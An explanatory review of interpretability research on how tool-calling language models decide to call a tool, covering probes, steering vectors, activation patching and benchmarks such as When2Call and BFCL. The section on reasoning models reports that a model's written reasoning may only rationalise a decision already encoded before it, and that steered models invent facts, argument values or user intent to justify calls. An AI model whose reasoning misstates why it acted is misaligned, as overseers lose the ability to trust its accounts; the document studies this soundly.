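# How function-calling language models internally decide whether and which tool to call

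## What happens when a language model calls a tool, and how can its inner state be examined?

Function calling, or tool use, is the ability of a language model to write a structured request that outside software then carries out. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot look up today's weather, and it makes mistakes in long arithmetic. An application can offer the model tools such as a search engine, a calculator, a database or an email client, and run whichever of them the model names. Developers now commonly train chat models to use tools, according to Hugging Face's guide *Tool use*. Toolformer, an early example from 2023, was trained to decide which tool to call, when to call it, what arguments to pass and how to use the result (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

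Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* that models now send messages, schedule meetings and issue refunds by calling tools, and that a retry may not undo the harm of a wrong call. Most research has judged tool use by checking the calls that models write. Almost all studies of what the network computes before a call appears date from 2026. They work almost entirely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the methods require access to numbers inside the network.

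### From a request to an executed call

Suppose a user asks "What is the weather in Tokyo?" and the application offers three tools: get_weather, search_web and send_email. Qwen's *Function Calling* describes the general procedure (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open-weight models). The application gives the model descriptions of the tools, and the model may call one. To do so, it writes out the tool's name and arguments. The application then runs the tool and passes the result back to the model.

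The user's six words are only a small part of the text the model receives. The prompt scaffold, which surrounds them, consists of role instructions, tool descriptions and a template for writing a call. Each description is a short record in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, with the tool's name, a sentence on its purpose and a list of its arguments. The get_weather tool might have one required argument, a location. The template for Qwen3, which Qwen's *Key Concepts* prints in full, specifies that every call is also a JSON object, placed between an opening and a closing marker.

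To produce its first output token, the model now computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (more than 151,000 in Qwen's case) and turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest setting, it then writes the token with the highest score. If that token is the opening marker, the model has begun a tool call, and if it is an ordinary word such as "The", the model has begun to answer in text. After the opening marker, the model writes the tool name, get_weather, then the argument, a location with the value "Tokyo", and then the closing marker. The model only writes this text. The application parses it, runs the function that contacts the weather service, and adds the result, say a temperature of 18 °C, to the conversation. The model then runs again and writes a reply for the user.

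In Qwen3, a tool call opens with the word "tool_call" in angle brackets, which the model treats as one token. A vocabulary listing in the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?* shows this marker as entry number 151657. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole analysis on this fact. If every call opens with the same token, then whether the model calls a tool depends on whether that token has the highest score at the first output position. Mistral and Granite models have their own markers, so the same approach works for them.

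According to Qwen, a message with a tool call may also contain other text, so a model can write an introductory sentence before calling the tool. A study that looks only at the first token counts this as a text answer. Qwen3 can also write out its reasoning before it acts, in which case the first token gives no information about the call. Gong and colleagues avoid this by running Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off. In their experiments on artificial tool lists, Wu and colleagues write the opening of the JSON call themselves, so the model has to continue with a tool name. This isolates the choice of tool by removing the option of not calling one.

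### Whether a tool is needed, whether the model calls, and which tool it names

Studies of tool calling often conflate three questions. Tool necessity is whether a given model would fail the task without a tool. The call decision is whether the model calls any tool, needed or not. Tool choice is which tool the model names when it makes a call.

Whether a model needs a tool, whether it calls one, and whether it picks the right one can differ on a single task. Suppose a model is asked "What is 235 × 48?" and correctly answers 11,280 with its tools withheld. It doesn't need a tool, but when a calculator and a web search are available, it may still call one, and it may choose the web search although the calculator suits the task better. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this product as an example of its easy level, where models can mostly do without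 tools. Unneeded calls, or over-calling, are common at this level. Sun and colleagues counted 864 calls by the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 750 easy tasks. A model may also fail to call a tool it needs, for example when it gives a wrong product of two thirteen-digit numbers without calling anything.

Each question needs its own kind of label. To measure necessity, Sun and colleagues make the model answer without tools and label a task tool-necessary if the model fails. The label therefore depends on both the model and the task, and a larger model may get a different one for the same question. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) instead sort their examples by whether the model called a tool. When Wu and colleagues predict a tool from the hidden state, they score the prediction against the tool that the dataset lists as correct, which may differ from the one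 the model goes on to name.

These labels overlap. If a model calls tools mostly when it needs them, anything that predicts need will also predict calls, so a high score on one label can be mistaken for evidence about the other. Separating the two requires cases where they differ, such as the needless multiplication call above.

### The parts of the network

The models in question are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B). At every layer the network holds, for each token of the text, a vector of a few thousand numbers. This vector is the hidden state, and it is also known as the residual-stream activation, because each layer adds to it rather than replacing it:

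new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output. A head at one position collects information from earlier positions, so a head at the end of the prompt could collect information from the word "weather" or from the list of tools. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and transforms what the heads have gathered there.

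Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last prompt token is the only prompt position whose hidden state can reflect the entire scaffold and request. After the top layer, the network multiplies this hidden state by a table of output weights to get the logits for the first output token. For both reasons, most studies look for the call decision at the last prompt token, although the relevant information must start out at the positions of the request and the tool descriptions.

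### Reading a signal from the hidden state

The most common way to read a hidden state is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on recorded hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. Write h for the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The probe has one weight per number in h, collected in a vector w, plus a constant b, and computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

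The product w · h is a weighted sum, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Each example is labeled 1 if the model called a tool and 0 if it answered in text, so p is the estimated probability of a call. Training adjusts w and b until the estimates match the labels as closely as possible.

Since a hidden state has thousands of numbers and a study may have only hundreds of examples, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. Researchers therefore test it on examples left out of training. Sun and colleagues trained a single probe on the last-token hidden states of all layers together, using 900 tasks for training and 2,250 others for testing. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and position they sampled, which also shows at which layer and position the label becomes readable.

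Probes are usually judged by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model called a tool on three requests, which the probe scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and answered two others in text, which the probe scored 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six ways to pair a call with a text answer, the call has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But predicting a call whenever the score exceeds 0.5 gets only three of the five requests right. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks cases, so a probe with a high AUROC may still need a better cut-off before anyone can act on its scores.

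Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. The Tokyo request contains the word "weather", so nearly any faithful encoding of the prompt will let a classifier predict get_weather. Wu and colleagues checked this with a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector. The encoder received only the request and had no part in producing the call, yet it identified the correct tool about as well as the hidden state did. A probe's success may therefore reflect only the topic of the request. Nor does a probe's failure show that the information is absent, since a network could hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

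### Changing the hidden state

To find out whether a signal matters, researchers change it and see if the behaviour changes. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the hidden state while the model runs. Esakkiraja and colleagues construct theirs in the standard way. They average the hidden states of examples where the model called a tool (μ₊), average those where it did not (μ₋), and take the difference:

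v = μ₊ − μ₋, and then h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of the push, which is towards a call when α is positive and away from one when it is negative. Gong and colleagues apply the same method to matched prompts to get what they call the tool-call vector. Wu and colleagues average over the requests for each tool to get one tool vector per tool.

The flip rate measures how often steering changes the model's decision. When steering pushes towards a call, the flip rate is the share of original text answers that become calls, so if 30 of 100 switch, it is 30%. When steering pushes away from a call, the flip rate is the share of original calls that become text answers. The two rates can differ considerably in the same model.

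Any large enough disturbance may change a network's output, so a flip means little without a control, usually a random vector of the same length as v. If v flips many calls and the random vector flips hardly any, the effect depends on v's direction, not just its size. Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare. Esakkiraja and colleagues used α values of up to 12 in most settings but up to 30 for one model on one test set, because the hidden states there were much larger. They also kept adding the vector while the model wrote its answer, whereas Wu and colleagues add theirs once, at the last prompt token. A flip under continuous steering is weaker evidence that the state before the first output token determines the model's choice.

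Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one the model produced on another prompt, rather than with an average. Gong and colleagues use two prompts that differ only in one verb. The model calls a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function, and answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. They run both prompts, copy the hidden state at one layer and position from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, and let the model continue. If the opening marker is now the most likely next token, the copied state was enough to change the behaviour. Repeating this at many layers and positions gives a map of where copying the state has this effect. The map can't show what the scaffold contributes equally to both runs, because patching only detects differences between them. Patching also copies the whole hidden state, so the result does not identify which aspect of it caused the change.

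Counting flips can hide partial effects, so Gong and colleagues also report how much of the gap between the two kinds of prompt an intervention closes. Suppose the marker's average logit is 25 on prompts that lead to text and 32 on prompts that lead to a call. If adding a vector raises the first average to 32, the vector's sufficiency score is 1. If it raises the average to 28.5, the score is 0.5. They calculate a necessity score the same way, by subtracting the vector on prompts that lead to a call. This score measures the necessity of the vector and is unrelated to tool necessity.

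### Tracing the computation to its parts

Steering and patching at the level of the whole hidden state can locate a decision, but they do not reveal how the network arrived at it. Direct logit attribution is a cheap way to start on that. The final hidden state is a sum of everything that the heads and MLPs have added to it, and the logit of a token is (apart from a final rescaling) the product of this sum with the token's output weights. The logit therefore splits into one term for each component:

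contribution of component k to token t = u_t · c_k,

where c_k is the vector that the component added and u_t holds the output weights for the token. A head with a large positive term for the opening marker pushes directly towards a call. The word "directly" is important here. A component in a middle layer may matter a great deal by changing what later components do and yet have a term close to zero. Researchers can check a candidate by patching that one head or MLP, as both Gong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues do.

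Heads and MLPs are themselves coarse units, and each takes part in many unrelated computations. Sparse features are an attempt at finer ones. Researchers train an auxiliary network, in effect a dictionary, to rebuild the model's activity from a large stock of directions of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, and a crosscoder learns one shared dictionary for several layers or several models. For a transcoder, Gong and colleagues write the approximation as

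MLP(x) ≈ b + Σ a_f(x) w_f,

where a_f(x) is the strength of feature f on the input x (zero or more), w_f is the direction that the feature adds to the hidden state, and b is a constant. Their transcoders for four layers of Qwen3-8B contain 655,360 features in all. To interpret a feature, they inspect the prompts on which it is most active and the output tokens it favours, and then give it a label such as "non-necessity". Setting its strength to zero tests whether it affects the call. The approximation always leaves out some of the MLP's activity, though, and a label is an interpretation that may fit the strongest examples better than the rest.

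### The test sets

When2Call (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) is one of a handful of test sets that recur throughout this research. It has 3,652 multiple-choice items with four possible actions: call a tool, ask the user for missing information, admit that the available tools cannot answer the question, or answer directly. A tool call is correct in 1,295 items, a follow-up question in 1,062 and an admission of inability in 1,295. A direct answer is never correct and counts as a hallucination, because the test set includes only questions that require a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues, however, describe direct answers as correct in about 12% of items, which does not match the count that Ross and colleagues give.

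*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) checks the structure of the calls a model writes, and also tests whether the model abstains when it should and how it handles multi-step tasks. Studies of inner states mostly use its simpler parts. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), for instance, uses 550 "simple" items and 200 "multiple" items. Another part, Irrelevance, pairs requests with tools that do not fit them. Esakkiraja and colleagues combine Irrelevance with Simple to get both calls and non-calls, but a probe trained on that mixture could in principle pick up differences in style between the two parts. BFCL and When2Call are not independent, because Ross and colleagues built When2Call's questions from BFCL items, so agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

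*MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests both whether models recognise when they need a tool and which tool they choose. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) reports that the first part has 1,040 queries. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that the selection part has 4,287 cases and 199 tools. In one of the four selection subtasks, models must tell apart tools with overlapping functions.

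ToolBench is much larger. *ToolLLM* (2023) assembled it from 16,464 real web services on the marketplace RapidAPI. An experiment "on ToolBench" may use only a small part of it. Wu and colleagues, for example, use a ToolBench list of 15 services from five domains.

*τ-bench* (2024) provides longer interactions, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. The model talks to a simulated user, follows a written company policy and changes a database through tools. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a task counts as solved only if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has told the user everything required. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user can also call tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). Gong and colleagues use τ²-bench conversations as ready-made long prompts and intervene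 at the next point where the model either calls a tool or replies. Their τ²-bench figures are therefore flip rates for single decisions, not rates of solved tasks.

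## Does the model register that it needs a tool, and does it act on that?

A model that calls a calculator to add 20 and 20 may have no usable estimate of its own ability, or it may have one that does not affect what it writes. In the first case, training would have to teach the model what it can do without a tool. In the second, training would only have to connect the existing estimate to the call decision. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by looking in the model's hidden state for information about whether a tool is needed.

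*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li et al., 2025) introduced MeCo, an early attempt to use a model's hidden state to judge whether it needs a tool. The model first answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it needs one. MeCo then projects the hidden state at that word onto a direction fitted beforehand, and uses the score to decide whether to trust the answer. On MetaTool's queries, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's decisions from 58.3% to 74.0% with a short prompt, but only from 61.9% to 65.0% when the prompt explained why a model might need tools and gave five examples. Because MeCo reads the state only after the model has begun to answer, and MetaTool gives each query the same label for all models, these results can't show what a particular model registers about its own limits before it writes anything.

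### Labelling need by failure

Sun and colleagues changed both features of that design. They label each task by whether the model being probed fails it without tools, and they probe the hidden state at the last prompt token.

Their benchmark, When2Tool, consists of 18 small environments with simulated tools and covers three kinds of need for a tool. The first is computational scale, where the model understands the operation but the numbers may be too large for it. These problems range from 20 + 20 to the product of an eleven-digit and a twelve-digit number. The second is the boundary of the model's knowledge. These questions range from the date of the first Moon landing, which most models know, to the date of the Accord of Velmorath, which none can know because Sun and colleagues invented it. The third is execution, where the model knows the procedure but may make a mistake while following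 it, for example when it traces a program through dozens of steps. Each kind has five environments with single questions and one that chains three dependent tool calls, and every environment has an easy, a medium and a hard level.

Averaged over six models, the share of test tasks solved without tools falls from 69.4% at the easy level to 54.4% at the medium level and 15.5% at the hard level. Even the easy tasks were hard for Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 37.0% of them without tools, so by this standard many of its 864 calls on easy tasks were justified. Llama-3.3-70B over-called more clearly. It solved 74.7% of the easy tasks without tools, yet made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy single-question tasks when tools were available.

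Instructions did little to help the model tell needed calls from unneeded ones. When the prompt asked for tools only if necessary, Qwen3-14B made 2,175 calls instead of 2,211 on 2,250 tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, it made 1,020 calls, but its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3% because it also skipped calls it needed.

Sun and colleagues then had the models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% on Llama-3.3-70B. We can learn little from these two results about how well the models judge their needs, because both models wrote that they intended to call a tool and then almost never produced a valid call. A task could therefore fail even when the model had correctly judged that it needed a tool. Qwen3-14B kept producing valid calls, and with the same instruction it made only about 1,600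 calls and lost less than two points of accuracy.

### Need or difficulty?

The probe predicted failure without tools far better than chance on all six models:

| Model | All tasks (AUROC) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.941 |
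| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.849 | 0.956 |

The probe reached an AUROC above 0.81 on every model with only 90 training tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that models "already know" when they need a tool but fail to act on it.

A more modest explanation is that the probe detects features that distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, such as longer numbers, longer lists and made-up names. It would then predict failure even if the hidden state contained no assessment of the model's own ability. Research outside tool use makes this plausible. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a probe on hidden states tracks problem difficulty, and that the model's uncertainty about its next token does not account for the result.

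The scores within each level rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the probe detects only the level. Such a probe would score 0.5 within each level, and the lowest value in the table is 0.831. The level also can't account for the overall result. Without tools, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 74.4%, 61.2% and 20.4% of the tasks at the three levels. At those rates, the level alone would give an AUROC of roughly 0.74, compared with the probe's 0.948.

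But each level pools 15 environments that vary greatly in difficulty for a language model. The easy level includes both "20 + 20" and the MD5 hash of "hello", a 32-character string that a small model may well not have memorised. A probe could do well within the level by recognising the type of task, without detecting which sums this model gets wrong. The probe partly transfers to environments left out of its training, which is evidence against it recognising only the task type, but it could still be using cues such as the length of the numbers. A stricter test would compare only tasks of the same type and level.

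Sun and colleagues ran one control for difficulty, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained a second probe to separate easy tasks from hard ones, with no information about what the model could solve. Each probe's output then determined the opening sentence of the model's answer, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. At one setting, the necessity probe led to 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task, and the difficulty probe to 82.2% with 0.469. At other settings, neither probe was better on both accuracy and calls. The necessity probe also had the advantage of training on 900 tasks, including medium ones, while the difficulty probe trained on 600 easy and hard tasks. The control therefore gives modest support for fitting labels to the individual model. It compares the model's behaviour under each probe rather than the probes' AUROC, and Sun and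 colleagues write that it does not establish independence from surface cues of difficulty.

### How often need and action come apart

If a model registers its needs but does not act on them, its calls should depart from its needs even where a probe can read those needs. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested this by measuring need and action separately on the same questions. They gave each model ten attempts at every question without tools, with some randomness in the choice of words, and defined the necessity of question x for model f as

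n_f(x) = 0 if f answers x correctly in all ten attempts, and 1 otherwise.

This standard is strict, since a model that gets a question right 93% of the time has slightly less than an even chance of answering it correctly on all ten attempts. The share of questions labelled necessary also rises with the number of attempts. On arithmetic, the average over the four models was 26.2% with five attempts and 34.7% with fifteen.

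The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems, from one-step sums to chains of up to 39 terms, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Cheng and colleagues then gave the models a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether they called it. In the table below, a "missed" call is a direct answer to a question labelled necessary, and a "needless" call is a call on a question labelled unnecessary. The figures are percentages of all questions.

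| Model | Arithmetic: missed | Arithmetic: needless | Arithmetic: total | TruthfulQA: missed | TruthfulQA: needless | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 23.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 38.5 | 15.9 | 14.9 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 54.0 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 32.8 |

About a quarter to a half of all decisions thus went against the model's measured need. No single bias explains this. Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often, but it skipped necessary searches more often than it made unnecessary ones. Both Llama models mostly failed to call the calculator when they needed it. Not every missed call led to a wrong answer, because a call counts as necessary even if the model gets the question right nine times out of ten without it.

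### Where the two signals separate

Cheng and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe, one to predict whether a tool was needed and one to predict the model's action, at every layer and at each of the last 20 token positions before the answer. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, and works well even when some labels are more common than others.

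The action was easy to predict, with probes reaching an MCC of 0.4 or more at most layers and positions in nearly every model. Probes could also predict necessity on arithmetic, mainly from the middle layers onwards, but did much less well on TruthfulQA. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast, with the necessity probe reaching 0.4 at 86% of the tested positions on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of an arithmetic problem shows in its surface form, since longer expressions are usually harder, whereas the wording of a factual question reveals little about its difficulty. Surface cues to difficulty are also a confound in When2Tool.

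Each probe has a weight vector, w_c for necessity ("c" for cognition) and w_a for action. Their cosine similarity,

cos(w_c, w_a) = (w_c · w_a) / (|w_c| |w_a|),

is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two Qwen models on arithmetic, the directions were partly aligned at a sizable range of intermediate layers and positions. In the late layers at the last prompt token, where the network settles the first word of its answer, the similarity fell to nearly zero. For Llama-3.1-70B it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA at the final layer. Cheng and colleagues take this separation as the reason why information about need does not reach the call.

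The geometry is weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. With the 8,192 dimensions of a 70B Llama model, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.01 in size. Probes with perpendicular weights can also give related scores. The covariance of their scores is w_cᵀ Σ w_a, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states (how strongly each pair of numbers varies together), and it can be large even when w_c · w_a is zero.

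To find out which stage causes the mismatches, Cheng and colleagues compared each question's measured necessity, the necessity probe's output at the last token and final layer, and the model's action. In most of the mismatches in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was right and the action was wrong, which they call the knowing-doing gap. Uncertainty did not explain the gap, since the probe's output was close to 0 or 1 in many mismatches.

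The tracing may include the 70% of questions that served as the probe's training data, and a probe usually looks better on those than on new ones. A further experiment gives a cleaner estimate. On held-out questions, Cheng and colleagues forced a call whenever the probe predicted need and blocked it otherwise, so any remaining mismatch is the probe's own error:

| Model and task | Mismatch of the model's own decisions | Mismatch when the probe decides |
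|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

The probe makes better decisions than the model in all four cases, but it still errs on 16% to 20% of factual questions. Some of the improvement requires no knowledge of individual questions. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for only 14.5% of the arithmetic problems, so never calling it would have cut the mismatch from 41.7% to 14.5%. Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic results are stronger evidence for the probe. That model needed the calculator for 40.6% of the problems, so the best fixed rule, never calling it, would have a mismatch of 40.6%, compared with the probe's 14.8%.

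### Steering the action

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the action direction, w_a, affects the decision by steering Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B along it, only in cases where the model had decided wrongly. They steered towards a call if the model had failed to make a necessary one, and away from a call if it had made an unnecessary one.

On arithmetic, steering towards a call corrected every missed call in both models, and steering away from a call removed 100% of Llama's needless calls and 94.5% of Qwen's. On TruthfulQA, steering away from a call removed 99.1% of Llama's needless calls and 97.0% of Qwen's, and steering towards a call produced 98.4% of the missing calls in Llama but only 66.2% in Qwen. Cheng and colleagues chose the steering strength after trying several. They report no comparison with a random direction, so the effect may not be specific to w_a.

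They did not steer along the necessity direction, w_c. They argue that such a test would be meaningless because no output of the model faithfully reveals its internal belief about need, and they describe the evidence from the necessity probe as correlational. But the number of tool calls is observable. If adding w_c changed how often the model called a tool, the call decision would depend on something along that direction, whether or not it represents a belief about need. If adding w_c did not change the number of calls while w_a kept its effect, the case for a disconnect between registering need and acting on it would be much stronger.

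### What "knowing" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model "knows" that it needs a tool if a trained classifier can predict the model's failures from its hidden state. Some of the classifier's accuracy may be achievable from the words of the request alone. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, predicting whether a question has an answer at all. On one popular data set, probes on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that saw only which words the question contained reached 0.87.

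Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for tool use in *Structured but Silent*. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, further processing, or a change to an external system. Probes on four models' hidden states got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers that saw only the text. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, such as one that asks for a figure from a report titled "Current Stock" but already includes that figure, the probes fell to 58–62% and the text classifiers to 36–39%. The hidden states held more information than the text classifiers could extract, but the probes still relied partly on wording. The labels also describe only the request, not whether a given model could handle it without a tool.

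In a stronger sense, a model knows it needs a tool only if it can say so, and the models did badly at this. When Cheng and colleagues asked four models whether a tool was necessary, the Matthews correlation coefficient between their answers and measured need was only 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. The models mostly acted on their answers. Qwen3-8B contradicted its own answer on only 2.1% of arithmetic problems, although being asked changed its calling behaviour on 49.3% of them. If "knowing" means what the model says, there is nearly no gap between knowing and doing in this case, and the error is in judging whether a tool is needed. In Choo and colleagues' test, the models named all three demands correctly for only 54% to 69% of requests. That comparison favours the probes, which learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models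 saw four examples in their prompt.

The model's output logits might also contain the information, with only the cut-off in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found this pattern in a task where models judge whether something is valid. The difference between the "yes" and "no" logits ranked the cases almost as well as a probe did, and for an 8B model the probe added only 0.008 to the score. Over-calling could have the same cause. The logit of the token that opens a call might rank tasks correctly by how much they need a tool, but exceed the other tokens' logits too often.

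On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Sun and colleagues used the probability of a tool-call token, with an adjustable cut-off, to measure the need for a tool. They then used this measure to choose the opening sentence, as they had with the probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 85.6% with this measure and 90.4% with the probe. Asking the model whether it could manage without tools, and using the probability of "no" as the score, gave 87.1%. At least in this model, then, moving the cut-off did not recover everything the probe detected.

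By the strictest standard, a model registers that it needs a tool only if it uses that information when deciding whether to call one. None of these experiments tests whether it does. The probes show that the information can be extracted, and steering along w_a shows that the decision can be changed, but none of the studies changed the necessity signal alone and counted the resulting tool calls.

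## Does a reasoning model settle on a tool call before it reasons?

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often hundreds of tokens, before it answers or calls a tool. If a probe can predict the call from the last prompt token, before this text exists, the reasoning may only justify a choice the model has already made. It would then mislead anyone who read it to learn why the model called a tool. But the probe could also succeed because the request makes the outcome easy to predict.

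Esakkiraja and colleagues favour the first explanation. They conclude that reasoning models can encode the choice of action before generating any reasoning text, and that this early choice shapes the reasoning that follows.

### Probing before and during the reasoning

They recorded the reasoning of two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on When2Call and on their mixture of two BFCL parts. In each run they took the hidden state just before the first reasoning token, at several points along the reasoning, and at its end. At each position, a probe predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool. They scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation.

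The probe's AUROC before the first reasoning token was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three. It dropped sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then climbed back to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its final prediction in more than 80% of cases, and the final prediction almost always matched what the model did.

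In the remaining cases, up to one in five, either the early probe misread the hidden state or the reasoning changed the outcome. The agreement rate can't distinguish between these two explanations.

In the larger GPT-OSS-20B, the signal also started strong, dipped and then recovered, at both the medium and high reasoning settings. Its early and late predictions agreed with each other less often than those of the other two models. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not steer this model because its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parts, would need a different steering method.

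### Steering towards and away from a call

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, they steered the other two models with their difference-of-averages vector, computed at the last prompt token. For each model, test set and direction, they used 100 examples not used to train the probe or compute the vector. The table gives the flip rates with reasoning on, in the order of the three strengths.

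| Model | Test set | Strength α | Calls turned into text (%) | Text turned into calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 26, 49 | 16, 38, 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6, 12, 26 | 11, 32, 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 9, 11 | 3, 13, 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9, 27, 58 | 29, 52, 79 |

Stronger steering flipped more decisions in every row except one. On When2Call, GLM-Z1-9B gave up about 10% of its calls at every strength. In half of the eight settings, most decisions survived even the strongest push. (The 49% for Qwen3-4B is slightly uncertain, because another table in the same paper counts 45 flips.)

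The control was a vector that separates "true" from "false" answers in ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction. Steering with it flipped no decisions in any setting, so a disturbance of similar size is not enough to produce the effect. But this is only one control, on an unrelated subject, and a vector for something closer to tool calling, such as "this tool fits the request", might also flip calls.

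Steering usually made the reasoning longer. When it turned Qwen3-4B's text answers on When2Call into tool calls, the average reasoning length grew from 420 to 735 tokens. When the same steering failed to produce a call, the length stayed at about 157 tokens. But reasoning sometimes also grew when a model kept its original action. On BFCL, GLM-Z1-9B's reasoning grew from 259 to 565 tokens when the model was steered away from a call but still made it.

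In all eight settings, the examples that flipped also had longer reasoning before steering, and in seven of them the difference was at least 40%. For instance, among the When2Call examples where Qwen3-4B was steered away from a call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 537 tokens where the decision flipped and 208 where it didn't. The model's decision on these requests may have been less settled from the start, or the vector, which acted on every token, may have had more tokens to act on.

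### What the steered models write

In one example, a user writes "play baby Shark" and the only available tool is set_volume, which changes the playback volume. Before the reasoning starts, the probe assigns a probability of 0.16 to a tool call. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasons that set_volume can't play a song and tells the user that it can't play the song.

With steering at α = 12, the reasoning starts in much the same way and even includes the point that the request is about music, not volume. The next steps are that the user might want the song played, that set_volume is the available function, and that the correct action is to set the volume to 100. The model makes that call, though the user never mentioned a volume and no volume setting would start the song.

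Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as the model rationalising a decision that the vector forced on it. But the vector was active while the model wrote each of these sentences, so it could equally well have distorted the reasoning, and the distorted reasoning may then have led to the call.

A second example shows that steering can change a decision even when the probe predicts it confidently. A user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe assigns a probability of 0.9992 to a tool call. When steered away from a call, Qwen3-4B expresses doubt about whether the tool needs a state as well as a city. It writes almost three times as much as it does without steering and ends by asking the user for more details.

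To measure how common such behaviour is, they asked two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare each steered response with the original and place the change in one of six categories. The first column below covers the 161 flips towards a call on which the two judges agreed, and the second the 88 flips away from a call, summed over both steered models and both test sets.

| Change in the steered response | Flips towards a call | Flips away from a call |
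|---|---|---|
| Invents facts, argument values or user intent | 108 | 4 |
| Notes an obstacle, then dismisses it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
| Hedges and re-evaluates much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavers between actions | 4 | 32 |
| Argues smoothly for the other action | 1 | 23 |
| No meaningful difference | 0 | 0 |

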